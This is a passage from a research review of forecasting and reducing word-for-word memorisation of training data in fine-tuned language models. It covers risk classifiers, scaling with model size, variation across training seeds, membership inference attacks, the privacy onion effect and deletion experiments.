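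The highest scores were not always the most reliable. On OpenWebMath, the target model Llama memorised none of the 1,000 sequences ranked riskiest, but about 2,000 of the next 4,000. A reviewer who checked only those 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that the forecast had failed.

### Four routes to memorisation

The one-step test also helps explain why a model memorises some sequences and not others. Borkar and colleagues sorted sequences by their starting loss and by how far one training step lowered it. They classed a sequence as having a low start if its average starting loss per token was below 0.1. They compared every other sequence with those whose starting loss was within 10% of its own, and classed it as fast if its drop was in the top quarter of that group, slow if in the bottom quarter, and moderate otherwise.

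They then measured overlap with other text by counting how often the eight-token phrases in a continuation occurred elsewhere. They could measure overlap with pretraining data only for Pythia, the only one of the three model families whose pretraining data is public. For overlap with the fine-tuning data, they compared each memorised sequence with non-memorised ones that had a similar starting loss and a similar drop. The table gives the results for Pythia on The Stack, with median counts for overlap.

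| Route | Share of memorised sequences | Overlap with the Pile | Overlap with fine-tuning data, memorised | Overlap with fine-tuning data, similar but not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | 18% | 97,500 | 6,000 | 3,100 |
| Fast | 44% | 637 | 7,300 | 2,600 |
| Moderate | 29% | 223 | 13,000 | 298 |
| Slow | 9% | 114 | 9,700 | 229 |

Borkar and colleagues conclude that overlap with the pretraining data affects how a model learns a sequence, while overlap with the fine-tuning data affects whether the model memorises it. As an example of the first effect, Pythia had a loss of only 0.08 on a standard cookie notice in FineWeb before fine-tuning, presumably because it had trained on many copies of the wording.

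Overlap with the fine-tuning data is more strongly linked to memorisation for text that the model learns less easily. Among slow sequences in The Stack, the memorised ones had about 42 times as much overlap as similar ones that the model did not memorise. Among sequences with a low start, the memorised ones had only about twice as much. Pythia may need little repetition to finish learning text that it can nearly reproduce already, and a great deal to learn text that is harder for it to learn.

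WildChat has an unusually large share of slow sequences, at 21% for Pythia compared with 9% or less for the other sources. These sequences are hard for the classifier to distinguish from non-memorised ones because neither their starting loss nor their one-step drop stands out, which is another reason for the poor ranking on WildChat.

The evidence from overlap counts is correlational, and for Pythia on FineWeb and PG-19, the groups contained only 2 to 27 memorised sequences. Enron was an exception for Pythia, with non-memorised emails sharing more eight-token phrases than memorised ones in three of the four groups. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to headers and disclaimers that appear throughout the archive. When they counted 32-token phrases instead, memorised emails overlapped more in every group.

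The classifier does not use phrase overlap, although a developer could count repeated phrases before training. Removing near-duplicate sequences does not remove repeated phrases, because a notice can appear in many pages and be cut at a different point in each. For example, two of the printed examples from PG-19 are the same copyright notice, cut at points only a few words apart. Adding phrase counts might improve the forecast most for slow sequences, where the current measurements are least informative.

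The results are also less reassuring for privacy because the examples are mostly public text, such as cookie notices, software documentation, Bible verses and Project Gutenberg headers. A forecast that finds these reliably could still miss a confidential letter that shares little wording with anything else. However, the same results suggest that a model is less likely to memorise such a letter after one pass over the data.

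### Reusing a classifier on other data and other models

The method would save little if every new dataset needed its own labelled run, so Borkar and colleagues trained the classifier on one source and tested it on the others. For Pythia, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.998 for every combination except those with WildChat as the target, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. The average AUC over all combinations was lower for the other two models, at 0.916 for Qwen and 0.876 for Llama.

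The classifier worked nearly as well across model families, with an average AUC of 0.924 when it was trained on one family's labels and used to predict another's, compared with 0.964 within a family. The developer still has to make the measurements on the new base model, because only the learned relationship between the measurements and the outcome transfers.

The sequences that one model memorises are a poor guide to what a model from another family will memorise. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models of similar size on the same web text, and found no overlap between the sequences that the three models memorised. Largely the same texts were compressible for all three, but text that one model predicted easily was often hard for the others to predict. The test may have contributed to the lack of overlap, because each family splits text into tokens differently,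 so a 50-token prompt ends at a different word. A developer who changes model family would therefore need to recalculate the scores used for the forecast instead of reusing the old list of memorised sequences.

### Larger models memorise more, and a fixed review finds less of it

Models from the same family memorise many of the same examples. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same data. The largest model memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest had memorised, and many more.

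A classifier trained on the largest model's labels predicted what the smallest model would memorise with an AUC of 0.999 on FineWeb, 0.971 on The Stack and 0.827 on WildChat. A classifier trained on the smallest model's labels was worse at predicting what the largest would memorise, with AUCs of 0.965, 0.909 and 0.734. The larger model memorises a wider range of text, so its labels include the kinds of sequence that a small model memorises. This breadth seems to matter more than the number of examples, because cutting the large model's labels down to the small model's number barely changed the result.

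The share of sequences memorised, m, rose with the number of weights, N, roughly as a power law:

m ∝ N^b

The power law's exponent b was 0.43 on The Stack, 0.39 on WildChat and 0.83 on FineWeb, so a model ten times larger would memorise about 2.7, 2.5 and 6.8 times as much, respectively. Borkar and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues had found that each tenfold increase in model size during pretraining adds a fixed amount to the memorisation rate instead of multiplying it. The power law fitted the fine-tuning results better than this fixed-increase pattern on all three sources.

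These estimates are based on only five model sizes. The 95% confidence interval for The Stack runs from 0.15 to 0.72, so a tenfold larger model might memorise from 1.4 to 5.2 times as much. That range is too wide to rely on when planning a run with a much larger model.

With a review budget of 1%, precision rose with model size and recall fell. The two are linked by arithmetic:

recall = precision × (share of data reviewed) / m

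If the share of examples reviewed is fixed, the exponent for recall should equal the exponent for precision minus the exponent for m. On The Stack, this gives 0.09 − 0.43 = −0.34, close to the measured −0.35. Recall fell from 29.5% for the smallest model to 8.8% for the largest, while precision rose from 52.7% to 71.0%.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to the growing number of memorised sequences, which no longer fit among the 10,000 reviewed. That explains most of the fall on The Stack, where the largest model memorised about 81,000 of a million sequences and even a perfect ranking could have found only 12% of them in the top 1%. It cannot explain the fall on FineWeb from 99.0% to 80.9%, because the largest model memorised only about 1,800 sequences there, which would easily fit. The ranking had become worse at picking out what the larger model memorised.

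The AUC was also lower for the largest model than for the smallest, at 0.909 compared with 0.969 on The Stack and 0.809 compared with 0.877 on WildChat. A developer who fine-tunes a larger model should expect to review more data and to trust the ranking somewhat less.

### Why fine-tuning is easier to forecast than pretraining

Biderman and colleagues could identify only 55% of what the 12-billion-weight Pythia model memorised by testing the finished 1.4-billion-weight version. The comparison with fine-tuning is not entirely fair, because 93% of the examples they flagged were correct, while fewer than 1% of those the fine-tuning forecast flagged on FineWeb were. The fine-tuning forecast also lets a developer increase recall by reviewing more text, which a yes-or-no result from a smaller model does not allow.

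The same yes-or-no method would also have low recall in fine-tuning. On The Stack, the smallest Qwen model memorised about 17,900 sequences per million and the largest about 81,000. If the large model also memorised 94% of the small model's sequences, using those sequences as the forecast would give 94% precision but only 21% recall. The classifier found 36% of the large model's memorised sequences when it flagged 5% of the data, and 58% when it flagged 10%.

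However, the small model's list would probably be better than a list of the same length from the classifier. The classifier's top 17,900 sequences would contain roughly 15% of what the large model memorised. A developer could combine the two methods by fine-tuning a small model on the data, flagging everything it memorises, and using the classifier to rank the rest. Nobody has tested this.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of forecasting for fine-tuning is that a trained model already exists. Its loss on each sequence shows how close it is to reproducing that sequence, and the fine-tuning run is short enough for this starting loss to matter. Borkar and colleagues made one pass over a million short sequences, which took at most about 980 training steps, compared with 143,000 in Pythia's pretraining. Before pretraining, a model has random weights and predicts all text equally badly, so there is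 nothing useful to measure. Eichin and colleagues needed checkpoints from the pretraining run itself.

A labelled run on similar data also helps, most of all for sources where low perplexity alone predicts memorisation poorly. Without labels, perplexity identified 89% of the memorised web text but only 39% of the memorised mathematical text.

### Where the evidence runs out

Borkar and colleagues tested one kind of fine-tuning, a single pass over plain text. They did not test instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and responses, or training from human feedback. Developers use both to turn a base model into an assistant.

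Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) studied instruction tuning in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, using models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. After each pass, they measured how many four-, five- and six-token phrases from the true continuation appeared in the model's output, in any order. Sequences that a model was about to memorise usually scored well above those it never memorised, and the gap grew with model size in the Pythia models.

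This signal appears only after training starts, but the experiments show why the untested cases matter. Models appeared to memorise more when instruction-tuned than when fine-tuned on the same data without instructions. Without any countermeasure, memorisation averaged 12% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and 26% in Llama 3 with 70 billion. Slack and Al Moubayed required a match of only 20 tokens and trained for several passes, so these rates are not comparable with those of Borkar and colleagues. Repeated passes are common in practice, however, and a single step on the base model may be a poorer guide to memorisation after eight passes.

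No one has tested the classifier on a model with more than 14 billion weights, and its AUC dropped at 7 and 14 billion, so it may not hold up at larger sizes. No one has applied it to pretraining either. A developer could treat a pretraining checkpoint as the base model and make the same six measurements, but the model would then train on billions more tokens, and the measurements might soon be out of date.

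The forecast also extends to near-copies. Borkar and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen, this time counting a continuation as memorised if it shared enough short phrases with the original. About three times as many sequences met this looser definition, and the AUC was 0.960 on The Stack and 0.931 on WildChat. They did not test whether the measurements predict that a model will paraphrase a passage, reveal a fact from it when answering a question, or become vulnerable to a membership inference attack. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters would need to consider all three risks.

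## Would a second training run memorise the same examples?

If a developer trained the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two copies would probably memorise nearly the same number of sequences, but not all the same ones. This difference limits how accurately anyone can forecast which sequences a model will memorise. Researchers have rarely measured it for word-for-word memorisation, because that requires pretraining a model more than once. Most of the evidence comes from membership inference attacks and from small classifiers, which researchers can retrain many times.

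### How chance limits a forecast

Let p(x) be the chance that a training run memorises sequence x, across all the random seeds the developer might have used. If p(x) is 0.9, nine runs in ten memorise x. One run memorises Σp(x) sequences on average. Two separate runs both memorise x with probability p(x)², so the fraction of one run's memorised sequences that another run also memorises is about

share in common = Σ p(x)² / Σ p(x)

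Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 sequences that a run is likely to memorise and 10,000 that it is unlikely to memorise, and that no run memorises anything else.

| Group | Sequences | p(x) | Memorised by one run | Memorised by both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 810 |
| Unlikely | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 25 |
| Total | 11,000 | | 1,400 | 835 |

Each run memorises 1,400 sequences, and the two runs have 835 (60%) in common. The unlikely group supplies more than a third of what each run memorises but hardly any of the overlap, because each run memorises a mostly different 500 of the group's 10,000 sequences.

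The total barely changes between runs. If the outcome for each sequence is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the total is

√(Σ p(x) × (1 − p(x))) = √565 ≈ 24

which is less than 2% of 1,400. A developer could therefore forecast the amount of memorisation almost perfectly and still be unable to name many of the sequences. In a real run the outcomes may be linked, since one unlucky seed could affect many sequences at once, and the total would then vary more.

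No forecast can be better than p(x) itself, however well we measure the text or the model. A forecaster who knew every value exactly and flagged the 1,000 likely sequences would have 90% precision and 64% recall. Catching the other 500 memorised sequences would mean also flagging all 10,000 unlikely ones, which would reduce precision to 13%. Sequences with p(x) near 0.5 are the hardest to forecast, because any forecast will be wrong about half the time.

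Even a complete trial run falls short of this ideal. In the example, a second run memorises 835 of the 1,400 sequences that the first run memorised, but it would memorise about 920 of the 1,400 sequences with the highest p(x). A trial run gives only one random outcome per sequence, so a developer would need several runs to estimate the underlying chances.

Small risks also add up when a developer retrains a model for each new release. If a sequence has a 5% chance of being memorised in any one run, it has a 46% chance of being memorised in at least one of twelve independent runs.

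The value of p(x) depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the data order is fixed, the starting weights are the main source of randomness. If the order also varies, some sequences will have a different p(x).

### Repeated pretraining runs

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights five times and compared the sequences each copy completed word for word. Their standard test gives a model 25 tokens from the start of a training document and checks whether it produces the next 25 exactly. The five copies completed similar numbers of sequences, but beyond a core set, few of the sequences were the same. The worked example shows the same pattern, in which most runs memorise one group of sequences and each run memorises a different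 part of a larger group.

The result also affects how to interpret experiments that remove text and retrain. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted the sequences that a model had completed and trained a new model on the rest. The new model would probably have failed to complete some of those sequences even if they had stayed in the data. Measuring the effect of deletion therefore requires a second run on the unchanged data for comparison.

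Existing results on the Pythia models allow an indirect estimate of the overlap, and it is much higher. Biderman and colleagues found that the 6.9-billion-weight model's list of memorised sequences predicted the 12-billion-weight model's list with a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.795. Let p(x) be the chance of memorisation for the larger model and q(x) the chance for the smaller one. If their random starting weights are independent, the models should have about Σpq sequences in common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives

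(Σ pq)² ≤ Σ p² × Σ q²

Dividing both sides by Σp × Σq turns the left side into precision times recall. The right side becomes the share in common for two runs of the larger model, multiplied by the same share for the smaller one:

0.884 × 0.795 ≤ (share for the larger model) × (share for the smaller model)

The product on the left is 0.70, and its square root is 0.84. So if a developer repeated both Pythia runs with new starting weights, the copies of each model should share, on average, at least about 84% of their memorised sequences.

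This estimate applies only to runs that use the same data order, because all the Pythia models were trained on data in the same order. That may be one reason it is so much higher than the overlap Liu and colleagues found. Another may be that most of what Pythia memorises has many copies in the training data, which should push p(x) close to 1. An average over the whole list can also hide a low overlap among rare sequences, where a leak of personal information is most likely to matter.

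Researchers now have the models they need to measure directly whether separate training runs memorise the same examples. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, so five of the model sizes now have ten seeds each, with different data orders. The paper reports that performance, internal representations and training dynamics are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. It suggests memorisation as a subject for further study but does not measure it.

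Ten runs would be enough to measure the overlap well, since it averages over many thousands of sequences, but they would give only a rough estimate of p(x) for any one sequence. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from ten runs has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. A sequence with a true value of 0.05 has a 60% chance of appearing on none of the ten lists, so a reviewer could mistake it for safe.

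### Testing the same weights twice

Lists of the examples a model has memorised can differ even when nobody has retrained it. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences they sampled from published lists of Pythia's memorised text, probably because of small numerical differences. This led them to question whether a strict 32-token match is a robust definition of memorisation.

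Their check gives a baseline for comparing seeds. If a second test of the same weights confirms only 80% to 90% of a list of memorised examples, the lists from two separately trained models tested on different equipment would probably not overlap much more than that, even if the seed made no difference. An overlap of 60% would then mean that retraining had changed much less than 40% of the list.

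This measure is only approximate, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text, which may be easier to reproduce. When comparing seeds, testing every copy on the same equipment avoids differences caused by the equipment, and testing one copy twice can measure them.

### Membership decisions that change with the seed

The most detailed evidence about individual examples comes from membership inference attacks, which test something different from word-for-word reproduction. Hayes and colleagues used the likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA. The attacker first trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of examples. For a given example x, about half of the reference models have trained on it and half have not. The attacker records the loss of every reference model on x, fits one bell curve to each group, and compares how well the two curves explain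 the loss of the target model:

ratio = (probability of this loss if x was in training) / (probability of this loss if x was not)

A high ratio suggests that the target model trained on x.

Chance matters when the two curves overlap. Suppose that models trained on x have an average loss of 2.0 on it, models not trained on x have an average of 2.1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio favours membership whenever the loss is below 2.05. About 40% of models trained on x will have a loss above 2.05 because of chance differences between training runs, and the attack will wrongly classify them as not trained on x.

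The analysis in Hayes and colleagues' paper differs between versions. In the first version, they trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, then examined individual examples in a model with 140 million weights. For many training examples, the chance that the attack would correctly identify them was close to 0.5, and the standard deviation of that chance averaged 0.143. An example with an average of 0.5 could therefore easily have a chance of 0.36 in one case and 0.64 in another, and the attack's decision could flip with the seed and the particular target model.

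The first version also includes an experiment repeated 16 times with different seeds. The share of training-set members that the attack identified varied most for the larger models and at the strictest thresholds.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Hayes and colleagues isolated the effect of retraining by training a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same data. The attack's AUC stayed steady at 0.752. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of non-members, the attack's results on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that it caught each of them in about half of the runs. Some of these members may have a true chance of being caught somewhat above or below 0.5, since a fair coin tossed 127 times often gives anything from 41% to 59% heads.

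These members are at risk because the attack flags them in about half of the runs, compared with one run in fifty for the average non-member. If the developer releases three separately trained versions of the model, the attack has an 87.5% chance of catching such a member in at least one of them. Finding nothing in one version is therefore weak evidence that the attack will miss the member in the next.

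### A stable core and a changing remainder

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) measured how the set of vulnerable examples changes across 12 runs with identical settings but different seeds. Each run trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of a collection of 50,000 small photographs.

The table shows how many photographs the runs had in common. The first two rows use thresholds with target false-positive rates of 0.001% and 0.1%. The third uses the 500 photographs ranked most vulnerable in each run. The last row applies the same calculation to the invented sequences from the worked example.

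| Selection | In both of two runs | In either of two runs | In all 12 runs | In any of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 |
| Flagged at 0.1% | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 330 | 670 | 134 | 1,153 |
| Worked example | 835 | 1,965 | 282 | 5,596 |

At the stricter threshold, just under half of the photographs flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Only 7.6% of those flagged in any of the 12 runs were flagged in all 12. The number flagged at least once was still rising after 12 runs, and Jebreel and colleagues expect that further runs would eventually flag a large part of the training set. The worked example behaves similarly, which suggests that the photographs also include a few that nearly every run exposes and many more that only an occasional run exposes.

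The full ranking was more stable than the set of photographs in the top 1%. Across all 50,000 photographs, the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.835, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the photographs in the top 1% in one run but not in another, about 70% were still in the other run's top 3% and about 90% were in its top 6%.

A reviewer who wants to find examples that a different seed would expose can therefore look further down a single ranking. Jebreel and colleagues compared selections made by threshold and by ranking, each with about 367 photographs common to all 12 runs. Across those runs, the threshold selected 4,833 different photographs and the ranking selected 2,280. The same approach might work for forecasts of word-for-word memorisation if most of the sequences that other seeds would add are near the cut-off.

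Changing the training setup changes the list further. When the researchers also varied the batch size, image processing, architecture and use of a pretrained model, the share of examples common to all the combined runs dropped to 2.5%.

### Randomness in the attack itself

Part of this instability comes from the attack rather than the target model. The reference models have their own random seeds, so repeating the attack on the same target can produce a different list. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for seven attacks, mostly on image classifiers, by keeping the target model fixed and building six copies of each attack with different seeds.

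They scored agreement as the number of members that both copies caught, divided by the number that either caught. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, the average score was below 0.4 for every attack except one, which simply compares the loss with a fixed threshold and so involves no chance. (Jebreel and colleagues cite this result as applying at 0.1%, but the 0.1 in the original is a proportion.)

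Most of the disagreement came from how the attacker shuffled and divided the data for the reference models. Giving the reference models the same starting weights changed the agreement score by no more than 0.05. Using more reference models improved agreement only slightly.

The results also depended on the choice of threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, repeated copies of the better attacks together identified about five times as many members as a single copy. For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the roughly 15,000 members were identified by every copy.

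Neither kind of experiment alone can show how much of the change comes from the target. Jebreel and colleagues retrained everything in each run, so their 7.6% includes randomness from both the models and the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the attack alone can produce a great deal of disagreement. Separating the two sources of randomness would require retraining the target several times and running several copies of the attack on each retrained target.

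A word-for-word test under greedy decoding needs no reference models and involves no random choices, so apart from numerical differences it avoids this problem. Unstable membership decisions are therefore weak evidence of how much a list of memorised passages would change between training runs. They may well overstate the change, because a passage that a model can recite has usually affected the weights much more than one that an attack can barely detect.

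### Fine-tuning from the same base model

Chance should matter less in fine-tuning, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. One small experiment supports this. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* trained a classifier three times, with different random seeds, on 6,920 sentences labelled positive or negative. It scored each sentence by how much the model's confidence in its correct label would fall if that sentence counted slightly less in training. The three runs ranked the sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

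The set-up made agreement between the three runs more likely, because the researchers trained only the last two of the pretrained model's six layers and the final output layer, so most of the weights were the same in every run. The score also measures an example's influence on a label, not the model's ability to reproduce a sentence. The result is good evidence that changing the seed need not change which examples matter to a model, but it does not give a figure for agreement between language models fine-tuned in full.

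Results from networks trained from scratch are less reassuring. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, added a tiny letter "A" to the corner of a single training image and tested whether the trained classifier reacted more strongly to that letter than to random patches of the same size. Some classifiers had memorised the letter and others had not, and the results varied significantly with the training seed. A mark that appears once in the data resembles a single confidential record more closely than a sentence in a sentiment dataset does, although these were small image classifiers.

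Borkar and colleagues used three seeds to repeat their experiments on word-for-word memorisation in fine-tuning. The AUC of their classifier had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 on each of the six sources. They conclude that memorisation follows "a structured and predictable pattern rather than being stochastic".

The AUC can be stable across training runs even when the runs memorise different sequences. Suppose the 11,000 sequences in the worked example belong to a dataset of one million, and no run ever memorises the rest. Ranking the data by p(x) then gives an AUC of about 0.998 for every run, because the memorised sequences always come from the top 1.1% of the ranking. Yet any two runs share only 60% of their memorised sequences. A high AUC therefore doesn't show how consistently the model memorises each sequence in that small pool.

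The largest Qwen model they fine-tuned memorised 93% to 95% of the examples the smallest had memorised, which is stronger evidence against chance. If the smallest model had memorised its examples mostly by luck, a separately pretrained model would not have memorised nearly all of them too.

The comparison is much less informative about the sequences that only the larger model memorised, which were the great majority. On the code dataset, they made up roughly 64,000 of the larger model's 81,000 memorised sequences, and we can't tell from these figures whether a second run of that model would memorise the same 64,000. Comparing the lists from repeated runs of one model would answer the question, and for models this size it would take little more compute than the fine-tuning itself.

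### Different models and the same books

Finished models from different developers differ even more in what they memorise. In 2025, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of each of a set of books they could extract from a range of open models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost in full, including the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*.

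These differences don't isolate the effect of chance, because the models also differ in size, training data and the number of passes over that data. A famous novel probably appears many times in a web-scale dataset, in full copies and in quotations. If so, p(x) for its passages may be close to 1 in a large model trained on all of that text, and close to 0 in a model whose developer removed duplicates or left out the collections that contain the book. A second run of Llama 3.1 70B would probably memorise Harry Potter again.

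Which passages of a less popular book a model reproduces may depend partly on chance. A publisher who finds three extractable pages in one release cannot assume that the next release will reproduce the same three, or that it will reproduce none.

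## Does removing the examples flagged in advance prevent memorisation?

Removing the text that a forecast ranks as riskiest can sharply reduce memorisation. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the riskiest tenth of their fine-tuning data, the memorisation rate fell by 40% to 50% on two sources and almost to zero on three others. However, experiments on image classifiers and on email addresses have found that deleting some records can expose others. Borkar and colleagues' published totals do not show whether that happened in their experiment.

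### Deleting the riskiest tenth

Borkar and colleagues ranked a million sequences from each source with their classifier, which predicts memorisation from measurements of the base model. They deleted the riskiest 1%, 5% or 10% and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest. As a control, they deleted a random 10% instead. The table gives the share of sequences that each resulting model memorised.

| Source | Full data | Random 10% deleted | Riskiest 1% deleted | Riskiest 5% deleted | Riskiest 10% deleted |
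|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| WildChat | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| PG-19 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |
| FineWeb | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting a random tenth changed the rate by 7% or less, so the smaller dataset does not explain the fall. Three training seeds on The Stack gave almost the same result, and the average rate fell from 3.71% to 1.86%.

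Further deletions soon became less useful on The Stack. The published rates imply that deleting the riskiest 10,000 sequences reduced the number memorised by about 7,100. Increasing deletions from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced it by only about 2,400 more, and the model still memorised roughly 17,000 of the remaining sequences.

The deletions did little harm to the model. Its perplexity on 10,000 new sequences from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. Accuracy on five standard tests of language understanding and reasoning changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, which is close to the measurement error. These are averages over ordinary text, so they would not reveal the loss of a fact that appeared only in the deleted sequences.

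Borkar and colleagues probably deleted examples from the same million sequences on which they had trained the classifier, which may have given the forecast a small advantage. On The Stack, the memorisation rate was 3.97% in the data that supplied the classifier's labels and 3.72% at the start of the removal experiment, but only about 2.0% in the separate sample used to test the ranking, judging by that sample's published precision and recall. The classifier had only six inputs, so it could not have learned much about individual sequences, but a developer with new data might see a slightly smaller reduction in memorisation.

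### The privacy onion effect

Some remaining records may be less safe than before even if the total falls. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using membership inference on image classifiers. They trained 200,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, and measured how often the likelihood ratio attack was right about each photograph.

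They deleted the 5,000 most exposed photographs, which were mostly atypical and sometimes mislabelled, then trained new models on the other 45,000 and attacked those. The table shows the share of training photographs the attack correctly identified at a threshold that wrongly flagged one non-member in 10,000.

| Photographs attacked | Share caught |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before deletion | 1.5% |
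| The safest 45,000, before deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

Deletion made the attack only about two and a half times less successful, because some photographs that had been safe were now exposed. If the other photographs had been unaffected, the attack would have become 15 times less successful. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, where removing one layer uncovers the next.

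They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noise in the scores.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs.
- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Freed capacity.** If deletion had made room for the models to memorise other photographs, filling that room should have reversed the effect. Adding 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled images did not.
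- **Duplicates.** The effect remained after they removed 5,275 duplicate photographs.

The effect turned out to be local. Carlini and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack:

advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

For the ten photographs whose exposure rose most, deleting all 5,000 raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting 25 photographs, chosen separately for each of the ten, raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. For randomly chosen photographs, 25 deletions chosen the same way raised it by only 0.08. A few similar outliers had been protecting each newly exposed photograph. The researchers point out that an attacker could expose someone else's record by requesting the deletion of particular records.

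Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain records from a trained model, often without full retraining, carries a related risk. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on six datasets and found that unlearning could make the retained records more vulnerable to membership inference. The paper's attack compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning, so it requires access to both versions.

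### Would the same thing happen with text?

Similar records affect membership inference and word-for-word memorisation in opposite ways. If a photograph has a duplicate in the training data, an attacker finds it hard to tell whether the model trained on that copy. Carlini and colleagues found that deleting one or two duplicates raised the attacker's advantage by 0.42 on average for five such photographs. But a duplicate of a passage makes a language model more likely to reproduce it word for word, so deleting the duplicate should protect the remaining copy.

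An onion effect in recitation would need competition between passages. Suppose two customer records begin with the same words and then give different phone numbers. Under greedy decoding, the model can produce only the more probable number. If the developer deletes the record with that number, the other number may appear instead.

This kind of competition should be strongest when an attacker uses general prompts that many records could follow. It should matter less in tests like those of Borkar and colleagues, which use 50-token prompts, because few passages share all 50 tokens, except in templates and near-copies.

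### Adding and removing people's email addresses

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* looked for an onion effect in language models. The researchers inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each appearing once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on it. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from web pages and searched its output for the addresses. They then deleted every address they found, fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data and repeated the prompts.

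The first round of deletions exposed a new set of addresses. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the original model, close to that of the addresses extracted first, so they were probably almost extractable then. A developer who ranks examples by predicted memorisation could therefore delete somewhat more than the expected cut-off, to include the records most likely to become extractable next.

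Chance may account for part of this effect. Five control models trained on the original data revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletion. But the control models used the same starting weights and data order, so they differed only through small variations in the hardware's calculations. Deleting an address also shifts the text after it into different training blocks, which changes the training batches much as a new data order would. A stricter test would compare the results with runs on the full data in several different orders.

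The study also found that adding data can expose people whose records were already in the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on 10% to 100% of the addresses, in steps of 10%, with each dataset including all the addresses in the smaller ones. They generated text by sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The model trained on all the addresses leaked 283 of them, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. It also leaked more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. In 41 of 45 comparisons between pairs of models, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the addresses they shared.

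Deleting related text can also protect a record. The researchers found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on other text. When they deleted text containing matching names from that later training and ran it again, all but ten of the addresses were no longer extractable.

Some would probably have disappeared anyway. In a separate test on four addresses, the researchers replaced the later text with other text from the dataset, and the addresses became extractable in only 36% of trials. The deletions may still have helped, but it is uncertain how much.

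### Copies that stay behind

A model can sometimes complete a passage even after a developer deletes it from the training data. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, the new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences when the researchers had removed only exact matches. When they also removed partial matches, it completed about 1%. The surviving completions came from near-copies, shorter overlaps with other text and predictable patterns such as counting.

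In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. A developer who deletes one copy of a confidential letter therefore also needs to search for drafts, quotations and forwarded versions.

Ranking sequences by predicted risk may help catch near-copies, because they should receive similar scores. If the forecast flags one version of a standard notice, it will probably also flag many others that exact-match deletion would miss.

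### Did other sequences take the place of the deleted ones?

The removal experiment offers a rough test for an onion effect. Suppose that the deleted sequences included a share r of everything the model would have memorised, and that deletion had no effect on the rest. After the developer deletes a share d of the data, the expected memorisation rate is

new rate = old rate × (1 − r) / (1 − d)

A higher observed rate would suggest that other sequences had taken the place of the deleted ones.

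Borkar and colleagues measured r, the recall of their ranking, on a separate sample. On The Stack and OpenWebMath, that sample's memorisation rate was less than 60% of the rate in the data used for the removal experiment, so the recall measured on it cannot be applied to that experiment. On WildChat the two rates were similar, at about 4.6% and 4.87%, so a comparison is reasonable.

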